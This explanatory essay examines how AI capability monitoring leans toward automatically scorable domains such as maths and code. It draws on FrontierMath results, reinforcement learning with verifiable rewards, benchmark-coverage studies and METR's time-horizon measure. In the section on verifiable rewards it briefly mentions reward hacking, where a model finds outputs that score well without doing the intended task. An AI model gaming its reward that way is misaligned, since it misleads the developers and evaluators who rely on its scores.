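# The bias toward automatically scorable domains in monitoring AI capabilities

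## Why cheap scoring shapes what is tracked

People who monitor AI capabilities want to know what AI systems can do and how fast that is changing, often because they worry about the harm that more capable systems could do. Most of their evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. This work tends to concentrate on tasks that a program can grade, above all in mathematics and programming, and to gather much less evidence on abilities that take people, time or physical work to assess. This bias toward automatically scorable domains is an example of the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where searching is easiest.

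The name comes from a joke. A policeman finds a drunk man looking for his keys under a streetlight and helps him search. After a while he asks whether the man is sure he dropped them here. The man replies that he lost them in the park, but the light is better here. *Joke*, a posting to a linguists' mailing list, reproduces a version from a 1932 boys' magazine in which nobody is drunk and the lost object is a five-dollar bill. In 1964 Abraham Kaplan introduced the story to social science as "the principle of the drunkard's search". Noam Chomsky has told it with more sympathy for the drunk, to illustrate that science in general has no choice but to look where there is light.

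An indicator set is the collection of measurements that a monitor follows to judge how capable AI systems are becoming. Automatic scoring means that a program grades the work, with no human judgment when it grades. The program might use an answer key or a unit test, which is a short program that runs a piece of code and checks the result. In a scorable domain, a program can score most of the tasks of interest at low cost. In a costly domain, a credible score needs human participants, expert judges, physical work or a long wait. Streetlight bias is measuring a capability because it is easy to measure rather than because it matters for the question asked. The sample tasks below are illustrations.

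| Domain | Sample task | What a score takes |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Count the solutions of a given equation | Compare one number with an answer key |
| Code | Repair a fault in a program | Run the unit tests |
| Persuasion | Change a stranger's mind about a tax in a ten-minute chat | Recruit participants and a control group, and ask for their opinions before and after |
| Scientific judgment | Choose which of five hypotheses deserves next year's funding | Ask several experts, or wait for the experiments |
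| Strategy | Run a small shop at a profit for a year | Wait a year, then separate skill from luck |
| Laboratory work | Guide a novice through growing a cell culture | Provide a laboratory, materials and supervision, and inspect the culture |

The field still assesses AI progress mainly with tests like those in the top two rows. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) calls capability benchmarks, which are built on tasks with verifiable answers, the dominant standard.

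### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose an organization monitoring AI capabilities has $10,000 to spend, and running a model on one task costs $1 (the figures are invented). If a program grades the answers for almost nothing, the organization can get 10,000 graded answers. If an expert charges $99 to grade each answer, it can get 100. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is half a percentage point with 10,000 answers and five points with 100. With 100 expert-graded answers, a real improvement of five points in a year could look like no change.

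The main expense of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, is writing the problems, because a program grades the answers at almost no cost. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet known in English as QbitAI, reports that each author spent some weeks on a piece of research and then reduced it to a question with a checkable answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, a computer runs the function for at most 30 seconds, and the model gets one point or none. Because the same problems can be reused, testing each later model costs only as much as running it.

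The cost of running AI systems on a benchmark is no longer trivial. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave each system a budget of $300 per problem on 68 unsolved problems, so a full run can cost up to $20,400 per system even though a program checks every proof. Automatic scoring removes the cost of grading but not the cost of running the system, so its advantage shrinks as tasks get longer.

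The cost of scoring still shapes which benchmarks people build. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual reasoning test as text only, easy to grade, and short enough for an expert to finish in several hours. The newsletter calls this format obsolete because models now do too well on such tests, and it recommends giving up at least one of these features, which means spending more time and money per benchmark. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats a benchmark's validity as something that use depletes: models solve the easy items, then the hard ones, and then the field retires the test or developers game it. Anyone monitoring AI capabilities must therefore pay for replacements repeatedly, and each time the cheap format is tempting.

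Automatic scoring narrows what is measured even within a domain, since a single question with a single answer is easier to set up than a conversation. *ImpactBench* cites an experiment in which 15 leading language models did about 39% worse, in relative terms, when the researchers spread equivalent instructions over several turns.

Human grading is not always expensive, though. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria they used for human contestants. Epoch AI suggests using other institutions that already judge people's work, such as law reviews, short-story contests and the best-paper awards of machine-learning conferences.

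### The same check can train a model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt a task many times and adjusting it toward the attempts that earn more reward. For open-ended work such as essay writing, developers often take the reward from a second model, which they have trained on people's preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, puts an automatic check in place of the second model. For a prompt x and an answer y, training pushes up the average of

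c(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here c is the reward from the check, typically a fixed amount for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The model in training is π, and π₀ is the model it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the answers they tend to give have drifted apart, and β sets how heavily the developers penalise that drift. No one has to judge the answers, so a developer can run the formula millions of times.

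The check c can be the same program that grades a benchmark. A monitor can use an answer key to 10,000 competition problems to test a model, and a developer can use the same key to train one. Nothing comparable exists where judges disagree. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that in such cases a reward drawn from human preferences varies from judge to judge for the same answer, with noise that grows in proportion to the disagreement, and that no deterministic check can be right on every case. Automatic checks also have weaknesses. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) points out that fixed rules do not extend to complex tasks and that hand-designed rewards are open to reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that score well without doing what the designer wanted.

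*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, generalizes this point, starting from the difference between doing a task and checking it. A sudoku takes a while to solve but moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Anyone can propose a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it does a population any good would take years. Preparation can also make checking faster. For example, code is tedious to check by reading but quick to check once somebody has written good tests.

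From this he derives "verifier's law": how easily developers can train AI to solve a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will eventually solve whatever is both solvable and easy to verify. Verifiability, for Wei, comes down to five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
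4. The result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely.
5. The check can rank solutions to the same problem, and not merely pass or fail them.

A competition problem with an answer key meets conditions 1 to 4, and averaging over many problems makes up for the missing ranking. Persuasion is slow to score and hard to score at scale, and the results are noisy because people change their minds, or don't, for reasons unrelated to the chat. Profit may be an agreed measure of a business strategy's success, but the strategy can still take a year to produce one noisy data point.

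Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark that fails conditions 1 to 4 would be unlikely to become popular, which somewhat weakens his argument. If hard-to-check tasks seldom become benchmarks, the record of solved benchmarks contains almost no information about how AI does on them. The mechanism is plausible even without that record. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* gives much the same explanation for how OpenAI's models went from school arithmetic to open research problems in five years. It says companies trained models on mathematics, where answers are right or wrong and a model can learn from its mistakes. However, Wei uses "proportional" loosely and doesn't measure the relationship.

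A task that is easy to check can still be hard to do. *FrontierMath Erdős* asks systems to prove or disprove conjectures in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step of a proof. The best of the five systems tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved two of 68 problems (3%). Scores may not stay this low, since Mint reports that an internal OpenAI model solved several hundred open problems within a few weeks.

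### FrontierMath Tier 4, July 2025 to September 2026

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 on July 11, 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to 量子位. Five days later, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini and zero for most other leading models. Epoch AI scored models on 48 unpublished problems, so one problem was worth about two points and the two figures hardly differ. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 97.6%, which fits 40 right answers on 41 unpublished problems. Astra also solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

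The first and last figures come from different editions. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7, after AI models flagged suspicious problems and mathematicians reviewed them. These changes may account for some of the jump from 38% to the 83.0% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the corrected set. They cannot explain the whole rise, because o4-mini would have scored about 46% even if it had deserved a point on all 19 faulty problems.

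There is also a conflict of interest, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems and their solutions. If this access had helped its models, they should do better on those 28 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% on them and 55% on the problems that Epoch AI had kept to itself, though it is an older model than Astra.

The scoring program compares answers and ignores the reasoning. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that AI systems had previously looked for numerical shortcuts and that Astra's solution came close to his own. A correct answer gets the same score either way. Even a complete and correct proof may be worth less than it seems. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports on a 166-page manuscript containing an OpenAI model's claimed solution to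 the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct, but those NPR interviewed said they had so far learned very little from it.

### When the tracked trend misleads

A simple model shows when a lopsided indicator set does damage. Give each domain an indicator weight v, its share in the indicator set, and a risk weight w, the share it would have if its bearing on harm decided the matter. Each set of weights adds up to 1. Let g be the number of points by which AI performance in the domain grows in a year. The index that the monitor watches then rises by the sum of v × g over all domains, while the risk-weighted level rises by the sum of w × g. The yearly error in the tracked trend is the difference:

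error = Σ (v − w) × g

In an invented example with two domains, the scorable domain has an indicator weight of 0.9 and a risk weight of 0.4, and grows by 15 points a year. The harder-to-score domain has weights of 0.1 and 0.6, and grows by 5 points a year. The index rises by 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 5 = 14 points a year, and the risk-weighted sum by 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 5 = 9. The monitor's index therefore rises 5 points a year too fast, which adds up to a 15-point gap after three years.

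With two domains, the error is the difference between the scorable domain's weight in the index and its risk weight, multiplied by the difference between the two domains' growth, here (0.9 − 0.4) × (15 − 5) = 5 points. The error is zero if the weights are right or if both domains improve at the same pace. In the second case, even a monitor who tracks only mathematics gets the right trend. The error can also be negative. If the domain that is costly to score gains 15 points and the scorable one gains 5, the index rises by 6 points while the risk-weighted sum rises by 11, so the monitor is falsely reassured. With more than two domains, errors can cancel by chance.

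Cheap scoring raises v in mathematics and code, and training against automatic checks raises g in the same domains. Researchers have tested experimentally whether those gains carry over to other domains. Unless they do, the natural guess is that the tracked trend runs ahead of the risk-weighted one. OpenAI's tables offer slight evidence of uneven growth. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, scores rose by 14.6 points on FrontierMath Tier 4, 4.8 on the biology test GeneBench Pro, and 0.4 on LifeSciBench, another life sciences test. This is one pair of models, and points on different tests may not be comparable.

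The model assumes that common scale. It also adds domains together, but some harms may require several skills at once, in which case the weakest skill sets the limit. The risk weights are judgments that can't be derived from a benchmark. The formula also assumes that the monitor measures g correctly, which stops being true when a test saturates. A score of 97.6% can rise by only 2.4 points, however much better the next model is at mathematics. If the scorable domain in the example hit such a ceiling and its measured growth fell to zero, the index would rise by half a point a year while the risk-weighted sum kept rising by 9.

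## How unevenly existing benchmarks cover human work

One way to gauge the imbalance in the evidence on AI is to count the benchmark tasks in each domain and compare the counts with the work people do. In March 2026, Zora Z. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Stanford University published such a count for agent benchmarks, in which an AI system carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. They compared 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the 1,016 occupations in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database.

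### Matching benchmark tasks to jobs

Benchmark tasks and job descriptions use different language. A benchmark task might be to implement bubble sort (a simple way of putting a list in order), while the nearest O*NET entry is about writing and maintaining computer programs. Wang and colleagues therefore had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, match each task to every relevant entry in two lists, one of work activities grouped by occupation and one of 41 skills.

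To save money, they ran the model on a sample, drawing random batches of five tasks from each benchmark until a new batch added less than 0.1% to the share of either list that the benchmark covered. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that they used every task from the smaller benchmarks and about 300 from most of the others, more than 10,000 in total. A benchmark with thousands of tasks therefore counts for about as much as one with 300.

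Three graduate students then checked the model's matches on 20 tasks from each benchmark. They accepted its choice of domain 92% of the time and its choice of skill 93% of the time. They would probably have agreed with the model less often if they had matched the tasks themselves before seeing its choices. Most disagreements involved vague tasks. For instance, building a music recommendation system could belong to media because of its content, or to computing because it requires programming. The model assigned 77.1% of examples to several domains, so the counts for different domains overlap.

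The study leaves out tests that a model can pass in a single step, such as exam questions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such tests already cover small pieces of work in many domains that agent benchmarks neglect. They also found only two usable robotics benchmarks and advise caution about their results on physical work.

### Many programming tasks, few management tasks

The DeepLearning.AI article gives the counts for three large domains. Total pay is the number of employees multiplied by the median wage, and the last column is calculated from the others.

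| Domain | Benchmark examples | US employees | Total annual pay | Examples per million employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 8,622 | 5.2 million | $564 billion | 1,658 |
| Office and administrative support | 3,186 | 18.2 million | $870 billion | 175 |
| Management | 676 | 11.0 million | $1,326 billion | 61 |

Relative to the number of people who do the work, computing has about 27 times as many examples as management.

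Physical demands can't explain why benchmarks neglect management, legal work, and architecture and engineering, because agents could attempt most of this work on a computer. Wang and colleagues had a language model label each occupational duty as mainly digital or mainly physical. Management came out as 88% digital, legal work as 70%, and architecture and engineering as 71%. Yet The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* reports that these domains account for only 1.4%, 0.3% and 0.7% of the benchmark tasks, respectively.

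Some of the percentages are hard to reconcile with the counts. If 676 management examples were 1.4% of matches, there would be about 48,000 matches, or nearly five domains per example, but only 8.5% of examples belong to more than three domains. The percentages may give larger benchmarks more weight. The Decoder also puts computing at 7.6% of US employment, although 5.2 million people are between 3% and 4% of the US workforce. The 7.6% may refer to digital work only. Computing is heavily overrepresented either way, but the exact ratios are unreliable.

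Employment is also the wrong measure for monitoring harm. Office support employs 3.5 times as many people as computing, but this does not mean it carries 3.5 times the risk. Computing includes hacking, so a set of benchmarks that looks badly skewed toward computing when compared with employment could be much closer to the right weights for risk.

### Almost nothing on dealing with people

O*NET sorts skills into four groups: taking in information, mental processes, interacting with others, and producing work. Jobs draw on all four groups fairly evenly, while agent benchmarks concentrate on two individual skills, "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers". "Working with Computers" has 6,840 examples, while guiding and motivating subordinates and developing teams have none. Wang and colleagues included benchmarks of social behaviour, such as Sotopia, so these zeros aren't due to leaving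 such tests out.

The two favoured skills account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. The calculation apparently divides employment among all 41 skills, and an even split would give each 2.4%, so the low figures don't mean that few people use computers at work.

Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 35 of the 41 skills (85.4%) and 56.5% of the work activities. The broadest single benchmark, OpenAI's test of office work, GDPval, covers 58.5% of the skills and 47.8% of the activities. These figures overstate coverage, since a covered domain may have only easy tasks. When Wang and colleagues split the records of agents' work into steps, they found that most domains outside computing, business and office work had few or no tasks of more than six steps.

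How much the gaps matter depends partly on how far software skill carries over to other work. A manager's budget and a lawyer's search through old contracts both involve software, and an agent that programs well may do well at them too. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks from 35 occupations. The two best of its 36 configurations, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, ran inside Claude Code and Codex, which are tools for programmers. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 45.9% overall, with 39.2% on computing tasks, 38.8% on management tasks and 47.8% on administrative ones. These scores give no sign that the model's ability is confined to software, though they can't establish that it is equally good at all three kinds of work, because the tasks may differ in difficulty. However, every JobBench task consists of reading files and producing documents, so the benchmark can't test work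 such as motivating a subordinate.

### Convenience and its rivals

Wang and colleagues attribute the skew to methodological convenience. They say researchers build benchmarks where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check, and neglect domains where goals are ambiguous and results are slow to appear. This is consistent with Wei's "verifier's law". But the study doesn't measure how hard work in each domain is to check, so it can't test the explanation. To test it, researchers would need to rate the domains on this and see whether the ratings predict the number of benchmark tasks among domains that are equally digital and equally in demand.

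Demand is the most serious alternative to automatic scoring as an explanation for the focus on programming. According to The Decoder, Anthropic analysed millions of interactions between people and agents and found that software development accounted for nearly 50% of agents' tool calls through its public API. No other industry accounted for more than a few percent. Researchers who chose tasks to match this demand would also write many programming tasks. The DeepLearning.AI article leans toward this explanation. It calls the focus on software sensible while coding agents are doing so well, and expects benchmarks for other work to follow.

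Demand probably explains some, but not all, of the skew. Well over three-quarters of the sampled examples involve computing, compared with about half of the tool use. The comparison is rough, because an example can belong to several domains and API customers are disproportionately programmers. Demand may also result from the convenience of automatic scoring. If developers first trained agents on work that a program could check, agents would have become useful for coding first, and customers would have bought them for coding.

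The training of benchmark authors may also explain the uneven coverage. People who build AI benchmarks tend to know programming, so they can write a coding task and recognise a good answer without hiring anyone, but they would need a hospital manager's help to do the same for hospital management. None of the studies discussed here reports what the authors trained in. This explanation is also hard to separate from convenience, since a task is easy to check partly because the checker already has the expertise.

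The clearest evidence that ease of checking determines which work benchmarks include comes from JobBench, which was meant to follow workers' wishes. Li and colleagues started from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated which of their duties they would like AI to take over. They picked occupations where this desire was high and total wages were large, then kept only duties that were "digitalizable, evaluable, and supportable". They wrote pass-or-fail criteria for each task, 35.6 on average, and kept a task only if several agents' trial runs together satisfied more than 90% of its criteria. A duty is therefore excluded if nobody can turn success at it into a list of checks, however much workers want AI to take it over. As a result, JobBench covers a wide range of occupations but a much narrower range of work. This single case shows that the filter exists, but not how much of the overall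 skew it causes.

### Convenient questions in academic benchmarks

Convenience can affect the choice of questions as well as the scoring. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a team of 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. They examined construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. About two in five benchmarks used convenience sampling, which means taking questions from readily available datasets. 12.3% of the benchmarks relied on it entirely and another 27.0% in part.

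The American mathematics competition AIME, for example, bans calculators, so its problem setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A model's AIME score would therefore be a poor guide to how well the model handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

In the same review, Bean and colleagues come closer than Wang and colleagues to measuring the preference for automatic scoring. They found that 81.3% of the benchmarks scored at least some answers by exact match with a correct answer, and 40.7% used nothing else. Only 13.0% used human ratings, and 1.8% relied on them alone. Code generation was the subject of just 5.7% of the benchmarks, compared with 18.5% for reasoning and 8.1% for alignment, which concerns whether models behave as people intend. Other subjects, such as medicine, can also be tested with an answer key. The preference for automatic scoring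 seems to restrict the form of the questions in this literature more than their subject, since fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The review doesn't cover benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which include some of the best known. The coding of the papers was only moderately reliable. On the 46 papers that received two reviews, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

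### What developers choose to announce

The number of tasks in a benchmark is a poor measure of how much attention it gets. AIME has 30 problems a year and would be a tiny share of 72,342 tasks, but it is one of the benchmarks AI companies most like to report. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, studied the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, most of which only one developer used. AIME 2025 was the most popular and appeared in 46.8% of the announcements.

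They classify ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks as mathematics tests and three as coding tests. Six of the ten are broad tests that they also classify as general knowledge. Their own breakdown by subject shows no mathematics questions in one of those six, GPQA Diamond, so nine may be a fairer count of the mathematics tests.

They also examined the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning, at least one of which appeared in 74.5% of announcements. Adding up the subjects in their breakdown gives these shares for science, mathematics, computing and engineering.

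| Test | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 100% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 82%, including some medicine |
| MMMU | 49% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% |
| MMLU | 33% |

Baack and colleagues conclude that these tests mostly assess "general" ability on technical subjects, especially mathematics. That is plainly true of the first two tests but overstated for the five together. Science, technology and engineering make up 42% of the pooled questions and mathematics about 10%, and the larger and older tests contain a good deal of law, history and business.

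The tests' technical tilt is better explained by their goals than by grading, which can't explain it because all five rely on questions with fixed answers. A program can mark a multiple-choice history question as easily as a physics one. MMLU, from 2020, was meant to measure knowledge, and the other four put more emphasis on reasoning. MMLU-Pro treats mathematics and physics as subjects that need reasoning, and history and law as subjects that mostly need knowledge. Humanity's Last Exam also required precise and unambiguous questions, and difficult questions of this kind are probably easier to write in mathematics than in history.

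Announcements are a form of marketing, and organizations that monitor AI may follow quite different tests. None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with safety or bias, for example, but developers usually report such tests in separate technical documents that Baack and colleagues left out. During 2025, announcements also began to feature mathematics, coding and general knowledge less often and agents' abilities more often. All 12 highlighted benchmarks for strategic planning were published that year, although in this classification the term means working out and taking the intermediate steps toward a goal, which is much less than running a business.

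## METR's time horizon, a trend built on automatically scored tasks

Counts of benchmark tasks show where people look for AI progress, but not how fast AI improves there. The best-known measure of that pace comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organization in Berkeley. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people, and a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes skilled people two hours. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model can work unattended, since models usually finish much faster than people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that the *New York Times* compared the chart of rising horizons to Moore's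 law, and that the chart helped build support for slowing AI development.

### How METR computes a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon measure using 170 tasks. The 66 shortest, such as picking the file most likely to hold a password, take people between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take between a minute and 30 hours and cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and some general reasoning. One of these, which takes a person about an hour, is to write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples. The last seven, from a collection called RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems that METR counts as eight hours each.

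METR timed experienced professionals on most of the tasks, for a total of 2,529 hours, and took the geometric mean of their successful attempts as the length of each task. The professionals had the instructions but little prior knowledge of the code. Outside contractors who were given some issues from METR's own codebase needed 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. An hour on METR's scale may therefore correspond to only a few minutes for someone who knows the project. Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect, since it makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

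Each model then attempts every task several times, and a program decides whether each attempt succeeds. METR fits a curve to the results. For a model with horizon h and a task of length t, the probability of success is

p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. Its input is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. It averages roughly 0.6 on METR's tasks, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

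Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 100 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A 25-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the chance is about 77%. A 400-minute task is two doublings longer, which gives log-odds of −1.2 and a chance of about 23%. An 80% chance requires log-odds of 1.39, so the task must be 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, or about 20 minutes long. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which is consistent with this example.

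A model that succeeds on 50% of tasks of a given length seldom has a 50% chance on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### Why a program scores every task

Risk partly justifies METR's choice of domain. Kwa and colleagues worried that capable systems could carry out dangerous projects on their own, and they chose tasks that draw on the skills of researchers and software engineers. Automating AI research, which could speed up everything else, would also require those skills.

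Practical needs largely shaped the form of the tasks. METR wanted self-contained tasks with clear instructions, so that neither people nor models would need background knowledge. Most tasks avoid images because models were better at text. Few tasks penalize a single mistake, partly because timing people on such tasks would have cost more.

Kwa and colleagues don't calculate how much time automatic scoring saved, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Eight runs of 16 models on 170 tasks come to about 21,800 attempts. METR staff who graded solutions to the organization's own code issues took 3.5 minutes each on average. At that rate, grading every attempt by hand would have taken nearly 1,300 hours, about half as long as it took to time people on the tasks. METR can reuse the human times for every later model, but without automatic scoring it would have to grade each new model's attempts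 by hand.

METR gave up some realism to score tasks automatically. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that automatic scoring restricts the format of solutions and tends to make tasks less open-ended and less dependent on judgment. Their tasks also involve no other agents and few scarce resources, and the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it.

### Messier tasks are harder, but the trend was similar

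To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task involves a novel situation, a limited resource or real-time coordination. A task gets one point for each factor that applies. The tasks averaged 3.2 points and none scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

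Models succeeded less often on messier tasks than the length of the tasks predicted, by about 8 percentage points for each extra point of messiness. But they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, the success rate rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

Forecasts change much less if all horizons are shorter by a fixed factor than if they grow more slowly. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a 39-minute horizon that doubles about every seven months reaches month-long tasks in 4.8 years. If all horizons were really half as long, that date would be delayed by 0.6 years, whereas if each doubling took twice as long, it would be delayed by another 4.8 years.

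The messiness results only weakly favour the fixed handicap. A program scored the messy tasks too, so the comparison can't show how fast AI improves at work that no program can score. None of the tasks was rated as messy as real research, either. Extending the 8-point penalty from the average task to a research paper would subtract between 47 and 96 points from the success rate, but that extrapolation goes too far beyond the data to mean much. The raters also picked factors they expected to trouble the models of the time, which may exaggerate the handicap. METR has since found that agents' performance also drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

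### Nine benchmarks in July 2025

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) used published scores on nine benchmarks to compare the growth of time horizons across science questions, mathematics contests, programming, computer use and driving. Where a benchmark reported only an overall score, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and estimated the horizon that would produce that score.

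| Domain | 50% time horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics and software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubles every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its graphical interface | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Separate method | About 0.6 doublings a year |

Exponential growth would quickly close the 50-fold gap in computer use, which amounts to log₂ 50, or about 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use would reach the software horizons of 2025 after 23 months. At the pace of Tesla's system, closing the same gap would take more than nine years.

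Self-driving is the only one of these domains that METR didn't measure with a benchmark, and it improved the most slowly. We would expect this if benchmarks over-represent the tasks on which AI improves fastest. But this is a single case, and driving differs from mathematics in many other ways.

The human times are also rough. For a mathematics contest, METR inferred them from the exam's time limit, and it calls each individual result noisy. More importantly, METR warns that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. It doesn't know how much time horizons on benchmarks differ from those on real work, or whether those on real work differ by a fixed factor or grow more slowly. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the same issue about METR's original tasks, which are all of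 the kind best suited to reinforcement learning. Agreement among benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about work that is costly to score, because the benchmarks may all be unrepresentative for the same reason.

### Later evidence from tasks that workers judged

A time horizon is meaningful only where longer tasks are harder for AI. METR therefore dropped benchmarks where the slope relating task length to difficulty was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. It excluded video understanding because models answered questions about long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones.

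Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, have since studied a much wider range of work, scored by people. They divided 6,648 O*NET tasks involving text among 41 models and collected more than 60,000 ratings from workers with experience in the relevant job. An answer passed if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits, and 60% of answers passed.

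Success hardly depended on task length. The log-odds of success were only 0.27 lower for tasks ten times as long. That is a slope of 0.08 per doubling of length, far below the 0.6 on METR's tasks and well under METR's cut-off.

Mertens and colleagues nevertheless calculate that the length of task AI could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than the four months METR found for software. They prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, and the formula shows why. With a slope of 0.08, an increase of 0.08 in the log-odds of success doubles the horizon. Doubling every 2.7 months then adds about 0.36 to the log-odds in a year, which would raise success on a task of fixed length from 60% to 68%. With METR's slope of 0.6, doubling every four months adds 1.8 in a year, which would raise it from 60% to 90%. Measured by success rates, AI improved much more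 slowly on the tasks that workers judged, even though the horizon doubled faster.

In the same data, computing and mathematical tasks had a slope of 0.29 per tenfold increase in length and a success rate of 55.6%, close to the 0.28 and 56.0% for management tasks, so the contrast isn't simply between software and other work. Mertens and colleagues suspect that the kind of task matters, because METR's tasks have more definite solutions. Mistakes in the workers' estimates of task length could also flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference.

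This evidence has limits too. Every task in the study had to fit into a prompt, and the models answered in at most 700 words, so it couldn't measure the advantage that coding agents get from running and testing their programs. The data also end in the third quarter of 2025.

*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a cheaper way to extend time horizons to new benchmarks, without a new round of timing people. It infers each task's difficulty from models' results and converts that difficulty into human time. But the conversion relies on a strong link between time and difficulty, and that link is almost absent in the tasks Mertens and colleagues studied.

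### The series since 2025

In January 2026, METR expanded its collection to 228 tasks and recalculated its estimates. The first four rows below come from that revision. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and the last row shows the latest addition to METR's tracker.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
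| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the January values for those models are somewhat too high.

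METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In October, Nguyen and Fithian described the chart as ending there. The tracker isn't a complete record of the best models, since METR has limited capacity and skips some releases.

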